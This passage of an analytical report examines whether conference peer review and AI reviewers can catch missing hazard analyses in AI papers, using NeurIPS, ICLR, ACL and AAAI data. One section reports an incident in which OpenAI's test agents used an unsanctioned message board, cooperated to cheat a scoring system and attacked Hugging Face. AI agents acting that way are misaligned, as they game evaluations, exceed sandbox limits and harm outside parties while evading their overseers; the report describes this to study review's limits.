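The first committee flagged 23 papers and the second flagged 22, with 3 papers in common. If every flag was justified, each committee missed more than 85% of the problems that the other found.

The committees agreed on 843 of 882 papers, or 95.6%, but two committees flagging papers at random at these rates would have agreed on 95.0%. So

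kappa = (0.956 − 0.950) / (1 − 0.950) ≈ 0.11,

using unrounded figures. For acceptance decisions, kappa was 0.34. The flags were probably not completely random, because chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers on average, and an overlap of three or more only about 2% of the time.

The fish-counting method from the discussion of referees' criticisms, known as capture-recapture, also gives an estimate of how many papers deserved a flag. The second committee found 3 of the first committee's 23 papers, so its 22 flags would be about 3/23 of the total:

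23 × 22 / 3 ≈ 169.

This formula tends to give too high an answer when the overlap is small. A standard correction gives

(24 × 23) / 4 − 1 = 137.

By these estimates, 16% to 19% of the 882 papers deserved a flag. Together, the two committees flagged 42 different papers, which would be only 25% to 31% of the total that deserved one. But the estimates depend heavily on the number of papers that both committees flagged, which was three. With the same number of flags but two shared papers, the uncorrected estimate would have been 253, and with four it would have been 127.

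Individual reviewers agreed even less. Of the 265 flagged papers in the whole conference, only 8 were flagged by more than one reviewer. If each paper had four independent reviewers and every flag was justified, this overlap would mean that each reviewer had about a 2% chance of flagging a paper that needed it, and the panel about an 8% chance. That is close to the 9.9% of inadequate harms reporting that referee panels flagged at medical journals. But if panels caught only 8% of the problem papers, the conference must have received about 3,400 of them, more than a third of all submissions. That is hard to believe, which suggests that many of the flags were wrong.

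### Were the flags right?

Each flagged paper was supposed to go to two ethics reviewers, and 202 papers received both reviews. Reviewers could tick a box if the paper had no ethical issue and could indicate whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue. Bengio and colleagues report how often at least one of the two reviewers gave the negative answer to each question and how often the two disagreed. The rest of this table is derived from those figures.

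| | Does the paper have an ethical issue? | Did the authors acknowledge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both said yes | 39% | 18% |
| Both said no | 35% | 47% |
| Split | 26% | 35% |
| Observed agreement | 74% | 65% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 54% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.23 |

The kappas were calculated assuming that, when two reviewers disagreed, the first was as likely as the second to have said yes.

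Ethics reviewers agreed moderately well on whether there was an issue, far better than the two committees agreed on what to flag. Their task was easier because the technical reviewers had already flagged the paper and usually identified the type of concern. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) describes the role as validating or disproving the flagged claim, though they should also mention any further concerns.

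The reviewers agreed much less (0.23) on whether the authors had acknowledged the issue, which is the question closest to whether a hazard analysis is missing. Some reviewers may have understood the question differently. Neither reviewer thought there was an issue in 35% of cases, yet at least one marked the issue as unacknowledged in 82%. These groups must overlap in at least 17% of the papers, where a reviewer said that the authors hadn't acknowledged an issue that neither reviewer thought existed. Perhaps these reviewers meant only that the paper contained nothing about ethics. The low agreement is therefore partly due to a confusing form.

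The ethics reviewers also found it difficult to judge whether a paper had acknowledged its harms without reading the whole paper, because the checklist's pointers to relevant passages were not enough. They each had four or five papers to review in a short period.

Bengio and colleagues say reviewers sometimes wrongly flagged a paper because they didn't like it, for example when it presented its results poorly. This may be one reason NeurIPS accepted only 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The conference rejected just one main-track paper on ethical grounds, so such rejections can't explain much of the gap.

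Even so, reviewers wrongly flagged only a small share of papers. If 35% to 61% of the 265 flags were wrong, depending on how the split cases are counted, reviewers wrongly flagged about 90 to 160 papers, or 1% to 2% of submissions. Their specificity was therefore around 98% or 99%. The main weakness of the process was that reviewers failed to flag papers they should have flagged.

### Correcting the estimate

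Wrong flags make reviewers look less sensitive than they are. Two committees will rarely wrongly flag the same paper, so wrong flags add to each committee's total but hardly ever to the overlap.

If 35% of each committee's flags were wrong and all three shared flags were right, the committees made about 15 and 14 correct flags, and each caught about 20% of the other's. The estimated number of problem papers then falls from 169 to about 70. If the split cases were also wrong, each committee made about 9 correct flags and caught a third of the other's, and the estimate falls to about 27.

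Some problems are easier to spot than others, which has the opposite effect. Both committees are likely to notice a paper on identifying protesters by their faces, but both may miss a training trick that happens to help fraudsters. The overlap consists mostly of obvious cases, which makes the committees look better at finding problems than they are.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Imagine that 15 of the 882 papers have an obvious problem, which each committee flags 40% of the time, and another 200 have a subtle one, which each flags 4% of the time. Each committee would correctly flag about 14 papers, with about 3 in common, much like the committees in the first correction above. The capture-recapture estimate would be about 72 problem papers, when there were 215. Each committee would therefore appear to catch 19% of the problem papers but would actually catch 6.5%.

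Nobody knows which effect was stronger in 2021. Each committee probably flagged between a twentieth and a third of the papers that ethics reviewers would have had concerns about. Even a third is far too low for peer review to serve as a safety check.

Papers with severe hazards could be easier to notice than the average problem paper, but the flag counts don't list them separately. Agreement among the committees on the worst cases would be more reassuring, but three shared papers are too few to show whether they agreed.

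### Papers that a keyword search found

Late in the 2021 review process, the program chairs searched the submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. They also searched for work on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. Both searches found papers that reviewers should have flagged but didn't.

*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers ran the same kind of search the next year, using terms such as "facial recognition", and again found papers with clear ethical issues that no technical reviewer had flagged. Neither team says how many papers its searches found, so reviewers' sensitivity cannot be calculated from these results.

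Like a switched outcome in a medical trial, a withdrawn dataset is easy to miss. The paper names it, but the name looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know that its creators have withdrawn it. Software with a list of withdrawn datasets can catch this almost every time, and Bengio and colleagues recommended running such searches systematically and earlier.

A keyword search for hazards finds only topics that someone has already identified as a concern. The invented web agent paper doesn't involve faces, voices or surveillance, so these searches would have missed it. Adding "web agent" to the list would return every paper on the subject, including those with a careful hazard analysis, and someone would still have to read them.

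### More flags since 2021

| NeurIPS | Submissions | Flagged papers | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (main track only) | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from the 2023 ethics review chairs' report (NeurIPS, 2023), and the 2024 figures come from a fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2024). The 2022 counts are uncertain because Luccioni and colleagues reported 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, while the 2023 chairs reported 362 and 112 and called their statistics preliminary.

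A higher flag rate could mean that reviewers notice more problems, that more papers have problems, or that reviewers make more mistakes. Reviewers made many mistakes in 2022. They flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing a category of concern, and the form gave them no space to explain. The ethics chairs had to read all 115 to work out what the reviewers might have meant, and found no apparent issue in 103. In the datasets track, 31 of the 81 flagged papers (38%) had a confirmed issue. The issue was minor in 2 papers, serious in 25, and severe enough in 4 for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

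The flag rate fell in 2023, and that year's chairs suggested this showed researchers taking ethics more seriously, but a change to the review form explains the drop at least as well. From 2023, main-track reviewers had to choose an area of concern. In 2022, 80 of the 362 main-track flags named no area. Excluding those 80, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. This rise does not show that reviewers noticed more problems, because some who would have left the area blank on the old form may have picked one on the new form.

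Reviewers have consistently flagged papers about datasets more often than other papers. In 2023 they flagged 11.0% of submissions to the datasets track and 3.2% of those to the main track. Security researchers, similarly, discussed ethics far more often in papers on human subjects than in others. Data may cause more ethical problems, but its problems are also easier to recognise, because a reviewer can ask whether people consented, whether the data reveals who they are and whether the licence allows this use. Reviewers have no comparable list of questions for a new method that could be dangerous when other people use it.

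Flagged submissions also increased at ICLR, from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026). They read the full review histories of 25 flagged papers and found that usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters. All 25 had been rejected or withdrawn, but the pattern matches NeurIPS 2021, where 97% of flagged papers were flagged by only one reviewer.

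More flags need not mean better detection, and the clearest evidence comes from the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs say that reviewers flagged 391 papers, of which only 75 needed a full ethics review. For the 56 papers with a recorded outcome, the ethics committee found no issue in 1, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting 4. So only 31 of the 391 flagged papers, or 8%, are recorded as having major issues or worse. The chairs were good at discarding flags that weren't worth pursuing, unless some of the roughly 300 papers they set aside also had serious problems.

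All of these counts start with papers that somebody flagged. As with the biology journals, checking a random sample of the unflagged papers would show how many others needed a flag. If about 8% of them had a problem, as the estimate of 70 papers in 882 implies, a sample of 200 would contain about 16 such papers. Checking the sample would take 80 people if each paper had two readers and each reader took five papers. NeurIPS had 377 ethics reviewers in 2024, and NeurIPS (2025) lists 641 for the following year.

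## Does a flag change the research, and does it come in time?

A flag prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. To see how authors respond, Nishi and colleagues compared flagged ICLR submissions that were rejected or withdrawn with their later public versions. They chose ICLR because it publishes all submissions and their reviews after the decisions, whereas NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

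### What authors changed after rejection

The collection covered 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. Reviewers flagged 2,498 of the submissions, and 1,857 of those were rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title, coauthors or scope before resubmitting it, so Nishi and colleagues looked for later versions by searching an index of scholarly works for similar titles, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They read the 601 best matches alongside the originals and kept the 446 they were confident came from the same project.

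Four researchers then coded the pairs. They found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and put each pair in one of five categories. In these categories, procedures include consent, release, data access and oversight, while methods include data, models, evaluations and experimental design. The coders called a change mainly rhetorical if it affected only the paper's claims, limitations or discussion of harm.

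| Change relevant to the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None observable | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

Authors therefore changed the research in 76 cases, or 17%. Some added safety evaluations, for example, and others removed details that identified people, introduced consent, or changed who could get the data.

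The 17% may understate how often authors fix a missing hazard analysis, because an author who added a thorough analysis and changed nothing else would apparently count as having made a rhetorical change. The 153 rhetorical cases could therefore include thorough analyses as well as token paragraphs, and Nishi and colleagues do not separate the two.

Authors also had no reason to change anything if the flag was wrong. If 35% to 61% of ICLR's flags were wrong, as at NeurIPS 2021, and all 76 changes followed correct flags, then authors changed the research after 26% to 44% of the correct flags.

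On the other hand, flags may have had less effect than the study suggests. Most papers change between one conference and the next, so some of the 76 might have changed without a flag. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two versions shows what changed but not why. Coding a set of unflagged resubmissions in the same way would provide a baseline. The coders met regularly to align their labels, but the study doesn't report how often they agreed.

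### Projects that did not reappear

A flag would have its strongest effect if it persuaded authors to abandon a dangerous project, but tracing resubmissions cannot detect that. Nishi and colleagues found later versions of only 24% of the rejected or withdrawn papers, leaving 1,411 unaccounted for. If authors abandoned one in twenty of those because of the flag, that would be about 70 projects, almost as many as the 76 in which authors changed the research.

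Most of the missing papers probably have more ordinary explanations. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) found later records for about 70% of the borderline papers that ICLR rejected from 2019 to 2025. Borderline papers are better than the average rejected paper, and the sample excludes withdrawn papers, but the gap between 70% and 24% suggests that Nishi's cautious matching missed many resubmissions. Many authors also had little time to resubmit, because 1,100 of the 2,498 flagged papers came from the 2026 conference, which announced its decisions that January.

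Some projects do seem to stop. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found no match in a large citation database for 23% of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, and these were concentrated among rejected papers that the authors had never reposted. Outsiders can't tell whether an ethical concern, low scores or a new job ended a particular project.

### Promises made in the rebuttal

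The 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read in full help explain why authors changed so little. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length in the rebuttal, and sometimes made partial concessions that are missing from the later version of the paper. They had a reason to concede while reviewers could still raise their scores, but after a rejection those reviewers had no more influence over the paper.

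Suppose the rebuttal for the invented web agent paper includes a promise not to release the model's weights. The conference rejects the paper because the experiments are too small. The authors run more experiments, submit to another conference and return to their original plan of releasing the weights. Unless a new reviewer looks up the old discussion, nobody there knows about the promise. The new reviewers may also miss the problem, since the two NeurIPS committees rarely flagged the same paper.

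Other authors disputed the criticism, treating it as a disagreement about their field's conventions or what background readers should have. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while reviewers who did not flag ethics gave it a 4 or 5. Authors in that position gain more by answering the technical critics.

Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three agreed. One said the resubmission was mostly similar, with extra tables and metrics, and that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another agreed that several concerns were fair, cut some material and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. This researcher still thought the central criticism was about presentation. The third had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin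 flip.

That last complaint has some basis, given how often the two NeurIPS committees disagreed. Authors who think a flag was bad luck will try a different panel before they redesign a study. But three volunteers are weak evidence about the other 22, and authors may not like to admit that a critic changed their minds.

### When acceptance depends on the change

Authors have a stronger incentive to make changes when publication depends on them. At NeurIPS 2021, the chairs consulted the ethics reviewers about what to require, then accepted eight papers on condition that the authors carry out specific mitigations. All eight papers eventually met their conditions. Bengio and colleagues explain that the chairs rejected a ninth paper on ethical grounds after deciding that its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due.

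The eight out of eight at NeurIPS and the 17% at ICLR come from very different groups. The NeurIPS chairs picked serious problems that authors could fix in the time available, in papers good enough to accept. The ICLR flags included minor and mistaken ones. Eight cases is also a very small sample. Even if authors met such conditions only 70% of the time, all eight would succeed about 6% of the time (0.7⁸).

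The chairs seldom used this power. The eight conditions and one rejection affected 3.4% of the 265 flagged papers. In many cases, ethics reviewers only recommended that authors reflect on the issue and discuss it in the paper. In others, they asked for steps such as further experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could get the data or code. Bengio and colleagues describe the process as "educational, not prohibitive". Authors responded to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%).

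### Public before the decision

A condition on publication has less effect if the paper is already online. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, matched ICLR 2026 submissions to arXiv, a preprint server where most computer scientists can post a paper within days. Of the 13,726 papers that received a decision, 37.8% were on arXiv before review began and another 13.4% appeared there before the decisions, for a total of 51.2%.

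The sample leaves out 5,063 withdrawn papers. Even if none of those were online, the share would still be 37%. It could also be higher than 51%, because a title search can miss renamed papers.

Early posting used to be less common. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted 1,486 early preprints among 10,297 ICLR papers from 2018 to 2022, or 14%, even though they counted any paper posted before the end of the reviewing period as early. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) reports that at ICML 2023, authors had posted more than a quarter of papers before the submission deadline and more than half before they received their reviews. That sample includes only papers with a record in a citation database, so it probably overstates the share.

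Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 computing researchers for *Everyone Else Does It*, and nine called preprinting a norm in their community. They preprinted to be visible among the huge number of papers and because they feared that another group would publish the same idea first. One researcher in language processing used to wait until a paper was accepted, but stopped waiting after the field's main conference dropped its rule against posting or publicising a paper in the two months before submission.

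Security researchers post preprints less often. *TopVenues* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) found preprints for 29.2% of the 2024 and 2025 papers at the four top security conferences, compared with 61.9% of the ICLR papers in Zhao's sample, counting preprints posted at any date. Security researchers' habit of warning vendors first may make them more cautious. Those who did post preprints still did so early, a median of five months before publication.

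Preprint servers screen only for basic problems such as plagiarism and offensive content. Cranor and colleagues point out that these servers lack the oversight of an editorial board or programme committee. Authors also can't fully take back a paper they have posted. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) notes that authors grant arXiv a perpetual and irrevocable licence to distribute their paper. If they later withdraw it, the server adds a notice but keeps the original.

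People also use preprints without waiting for referees. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that preprints made up 41.9% of 4,451 citations to research articles in public comments on AI regulation. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

Early posting could make the review more lenient, because it reveals who wrote the paper. Ibrahim and colleagues compared borderline ICLR papers that had the same scores, with and without an author from a top-25 computer science institution. When a preprint had revealed who wrote the paper, area chairs accepted papers without such an author 3.4 percentage points less often than those with one, compared with a gap of 0.2 points when no preprint had. An area chair might similarly assume that a famous laboratory has already thought about safety, although the study did not test this.

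ICLR publishes rejected submissions too, so waiting for its decision doesn't keep a dangerous method private. If a referee had persuaded the conference to reject the web agent paper for explaining how to pass bot tests, people could still have read the method.

### Reports that no conference reviews

AI companies often release a new model with a report that they publish themselves. The share of influential work that appears this way is hard to estimate, because a report that never goes to a conference leaves no submission record to count. Of the 921 preprints cited in the comments on AI regulation, 520 had not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, which gives a rough idea of how much unreviewed work gets used. But those 520 came from universities as well as companies, and some may have been too recent to have been published in one.

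The Chinese company DeepSeek eventually put a major model, R1, through peer review. It had released R1, which was designed for reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, in January 2025, along with a preprint and weights that anyone could download. By the time *Nature* published the reviewed paper, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

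The journal's process still had some value. In documents accompanying the reviewed version, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1's success had depended on training it on rivals' outputs. But if a referee had found a severe hazard in the model, neither *Nature* nor DeepSeek could have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

### Harm before there is a paper

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), had used an unsanctioned message board. They had developed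 a way to cheat on the test and worked together for days on getting the scoring system to accept it.

Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face directly. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

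No conference could have intervened, because there was no paper to review. If OpenAI later submitted a paper about the test, reviewers could require a full account of the attack, which might help other laboratories avoid a similar one. To protect the victim, Hugging Face, someone at OpenAI, or an outsider it had given access, would have had to ask before the test began which outside systems the agents could reach and who would notice if they reached one.

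The incident was extreme, but referees usually arrive after the experiments are over, as they did with the flawed Linux patches.

### What review can still affect

Referees can therefore do almost nothing about the experiment, one of the three sources of harm. They can influence it only indirectly, if researchers expect questions and plan their next study more carefully. Some security researchers say they have done this, but Nishi's interviews give little sign of it among AI researchers.

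Review can limit harm from published knowledge only if the authors have kept the paper private and the conference would keep it private after rejecting it. Suppose, as before, that 20 of 10,000 submissions contain a severe unanalysed hazard. If reviewers flag a third of these, the most favourable estimate from NeurIPS 2021, they flag about 7. If researchers post hazardous papers as often as ICLR 2026 authors posted theirs, only about 3 of those 7 would still be unpublished when the conference decides.

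Peer review has the most influence over release, because researchers can post a paper without releasing the model. The web agent's developers could have posted their paper months earlier and still be holding back the weights, the code and the browsing sessions. A conference could then accept the paper on the condition that they test the safeguards before release, or offer the agent only as a hosted service. Once they have uploaded the weights, a referee can ask for little more than a warning.

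## Can AI reviewers find what a paper leaves out?

AI reviewers are language models, or systems built around them, that read a paper and list its problems. A language model can write a referee report for less than a dollar. Authors could use one before they release anything, and conferences have started to use AI reviewers too. These reviewers could help with missing hazard analyses only if they notice what a paper leaves out. Most studies have only compared AI reviews with human ones, and researchers who planted errors in papers have often inserted wrong statements rather than deleting content.

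### Seven errors that every system missed

Litvak planted 10 errors in each of 10 psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. The first set of errors was too basic, and the models found them easily. Litvak had to delete text to make the test hard enough. One deletion removed a statistical step that a meta-analysis requires, and another removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

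The papers then went through several versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini and two commercial review tools. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink (commercial) | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
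| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Together, the systems caught 93. Even the weakest system matched the *BMJ*'s referees, who found about 30% of major planted errors, although the papers and errors were very different.

The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions, which makes them similar to a missing hazard analysis. One paper had lost its statement about preregistration (a public record of a study's plan, made before the study) and its assurance that the authors had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

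The systems tended to miss some of the same errors. If the 11 systems in Litvak's results table had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Running the same model three times did not reveal any more errors.

It is less clear how much harder the deletions were to catch, because the paper doesn't say how many of the 100 planted errors were deletions. If 50 were, the pooled systems caught 86% of them, and seven misses chosen at random would all be deletions less than 1% of the time. If 80 were, the systems caught 91%, and seven random misses would all be deletions about 20% of the time. Some of the seven may also have been unfair tests, since Litvak checked only a sample of the planted errors by hand.

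Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper to catch about seven planted errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. The tests ran between March and June 2026. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested and may well catch some of the seven.

### Why language models overlook deletions

A simpler test helps separate noticing a gap from understanding a paper. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models poems, number sequences and proposed software changes, each alongside a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted. The models had to identify the missing lines, which a short conventional program could do perfectly.

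They scored the answers with F1, which combines recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed) and precision (the share of listed lines that were really missing):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, averaged 71.2%. No model scored above 40.0% on the software changes. When Fu and colleagues inserted stray lines instead of deleting real ones, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on software. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that AI reviewers may struggle to notice a single omission in a paper.

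Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which most language models draw information from different parts of a text. At each point, the model compares a list of numbers called a query, *q*, with a key, *k*, for every piece of text it can see. It then mixes the information from those pieces according to how well they match. The weight on piece *i* is

*w*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*),

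where *d* is the length of the lists. Every piece of text has a key, but a deleted line has none, so it can't receive any weight. The model has to infer the gap from the lines around it.

To test this idea, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on software changes rose from 35.7% to 64.9%, and the other two models they tried also improved. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would help a person doing the same task.

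These models date from 2025 or earlier. Their task is easier than refereeing in one way, because the model sees the complete original, which a referee never does. But a missing hazard analysis may be easier to notice than a missing line of a poem, because it is a much larger gap. A specific question on a review form may work somewhat like the marker, by giving the model something present in the text to connect the gap to.

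AI reviewers can also invent content to fill a gap in a paper. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two older open-weight models ICLR submissions with the figures removed, and told them to write "not assessable" where they would normally assess a figure. Half of the resulting reviews described figures anyway. A model could similarly credit a paper with safeguards that the paper never mentions.

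### Benchmarks that need an error to point at

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors on a larger scale, altering equations, claims, reasoning and experimental details in papers from eight fields. The best system, which used GPT-5.5 to check one passage at a time against a running summary of the paper, caught 71.6% of the errors. Six models run through the same system together caught 83.3%.

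That is close to Litvak's 71, but the two figures measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the reviewer's comment quoted the altered text and explained what was wrong with it. A deletion leaves no text to quote, so their method could not have counted one as caught. Much of this research similarly focuses on errors with a definite location. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify and locate an error. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) plants contradictions in AI conference papers. These choices make scoring more reliable, but a high score is then little evidence that a model can find omissions.

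Some of the planted errors resemble omissions, because the reviewer has to compare the paper with something outside it to catch them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers, including false descriptions of what a cited paper had found. When asked only for a referee report, three leading models caught 4% to 22% of these citation errors in the astrophysics papers, and 27% to 67% of general errors such as internal contradictions.

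One system, Skepthical, had to fetch the cited papers and read them. It caught 47% of the astrophysics citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. Its advantage disappeared on the machine learning papers, where several other systems reached 58% to 60%, apparently because their models had already learned the literature in training.

If hazards work the same way, an AI reviewer might do well at finding dangers that people have often written about, such as hidden text that hijacks a web agent. It would have more trouble with a new danger that isn't described in anything it has read or can retrieve.

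A hazard can also be in a part of the paper that gets little attention. Teo and colleagues mapped how each paper's statements supported its main claims, and found that systems were less likely to catch a contradiction the further it was from a main claim. In the invented web agent paper, the trick for passing bot tests might be a minor training detail.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared AI reviews with human ones for 70 conference papers. Human referees wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty. On average, they raised nine of these broader concerns per paper that none of three AI systems raised. A missing hazard analysis is also a concern about the whole paper, which suggests AI reviewers could overlook it. However, the study cites 2024 research by Liang and colleagues in which GPT-4's feedback emphasised the broader implications of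 papers. Current AI reviewers may discuss consequences when something prompts them to.

### An open request and a specific question

A request to an AI reviewer can be open, such as "Review this paper", or it can specify what to look for, such as "Does this paper analyse misuse of the released model?" Three studies compared an open request with more specific instructions, but none tested instructions about harm.

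The largest study comes from AAAI, a major AI conference. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built a system that examines a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. They planted 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference and compared this system with a single general prompt. Zubeldia and colleagues compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of instructions. Alharbi added an instruction to check the paper's numbers, figures and tables against one another.

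| Reviewer and papers | Errors caught with an open request | Errors caught with specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 system, AI papers | 42.9% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics papers | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics papers | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics papers | 11.9% | 37.3% |
| Two older open-weight models, ICLR papers | 12.1% | 22.2% |

Specific instructions helped in most cases, sometimes a great deal. The AAAI result is the most relevant to hazards because each stage was designed to find one kind of fault and was better at finding it than the other stages. Part of the gain may have come from extra computation and tools, since two stages could run code and another could search the web.

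GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing, perhaps because a strong model asked for a referee report already checks the arithmetic and the logic, as referees are supposed to do. The model might not check for hazards without a prompt, though, because referees seldom discuss them and a model that imitates a typical referee would leave them out too.

The wording of the question also matters. "Does this paper analyse misuse?" is mostly a question about whether the topic appears, and a model could answer "yes" after finding two sentences on responsible use. A more demanding instruction would be to list what a stranger could do with the released web agent, then say which of these uses the paper analyses and what evidence it gives for each safeguard. The model would have to make its own list of hazards before relying on the paper's list, as Barrett's team recommends for human reviewers. None of the three studies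 tested an instruction like this.

An example from Kim and colleagues suggests that AI reviewers can do something similar for technical failures. An AI reviewer criticised a physical sciences paper for leaving a central calculation unprotected against a known numerical problem. It noted that the manuscript described no safeguard, identified the unprotected line in the code, quoted the software's documentation on how the function could fail, and reported that a small test had triggered the failure. This was a real omission, supported by evidence from outside the paper's text. But the reviewer had the source code, and a programmer could reproduce the problem in seconds, whereas nobody can check that quickly whether fraudsters would use a web agent.

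### How many of the complaints are wrong?

A reviewer told to look for gaps may report some that don't exist. Alharbi's experiment can't show whether the models did this, because they received the checking instruction only for papers that contained planted errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues ran their reviewers on clean copies of the papers. They report false-positive rates below 10% for most systems, though the rates varied with the prompt. Complaints about mathematics were the main source of false positives. The rates cover only definite complaints that judges or software could check. They exclude points open to interpretation, and whether a paper needs a hazard analysis will often be one of those.

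Users' votes offer a rougher measure. Nguyen and colleagues put their best-performing review system online with an earlier Claude model, and users liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283. A language model then sorted the disliked comments by likely reason. It classed 109 as false positives and another 43 as unreasonable requests for detail that the paper could fairly leave out, which are false alarms about omissions. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the overall rate is unknown.

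The choice of system seems to make a large difference here. Kim and colleagues report that 95.5% of their own review tool's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 57.6% for OpenAIReview, which Nguyen and colleagues had put online. Kim and colleagues have an interest in the result because they were testing their own tool. Even so, a conference could not assume that a system that finds many errors also makes few mistakes.

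### AI reviews at a real conference

AAAI's 2026 conference gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review. Biswas and colleagues generated all the reviews in less than a day, at under $1 per paper. The organisers clearly labelled the AI reviews, left scores out of them, and kept all the human reviewers.

In a survey, 53.9% of respondents called the AI reviews useful and 20.2% disagreed. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues. Among the reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Because the survey was voluntary, people with strong opinions may have been more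 likely to answer.

The pilot provides little evidence about hazards, because none of its five stages was about harm. Even the significance stage mainly compared the paper with earlier work. A second language model looked for ethical concerns about the papers, but it saw only the finished reviews, so it could not find a hazard that the first model had not mentioned. The organisers inspected the reviews it flagged and report ethical concerns about a few papers, including possible breaches of software licences and a dataset that might reveal people's identities.

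AAAI could have added a sixth stage for hazards, and the benchmark results suggest that a dedicated stage would find more than a general prompt. The final review would also have to keep what that stage found. Of the errors planted for the significance stage, the stage caught 53%, but only 45% appeared in the final review, because the system lost some when it combined and revised its findings.

Someone must also act on the review. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. A warning about a severe hazard might influence them more than an ordinary comment, but AAAI did not test that.

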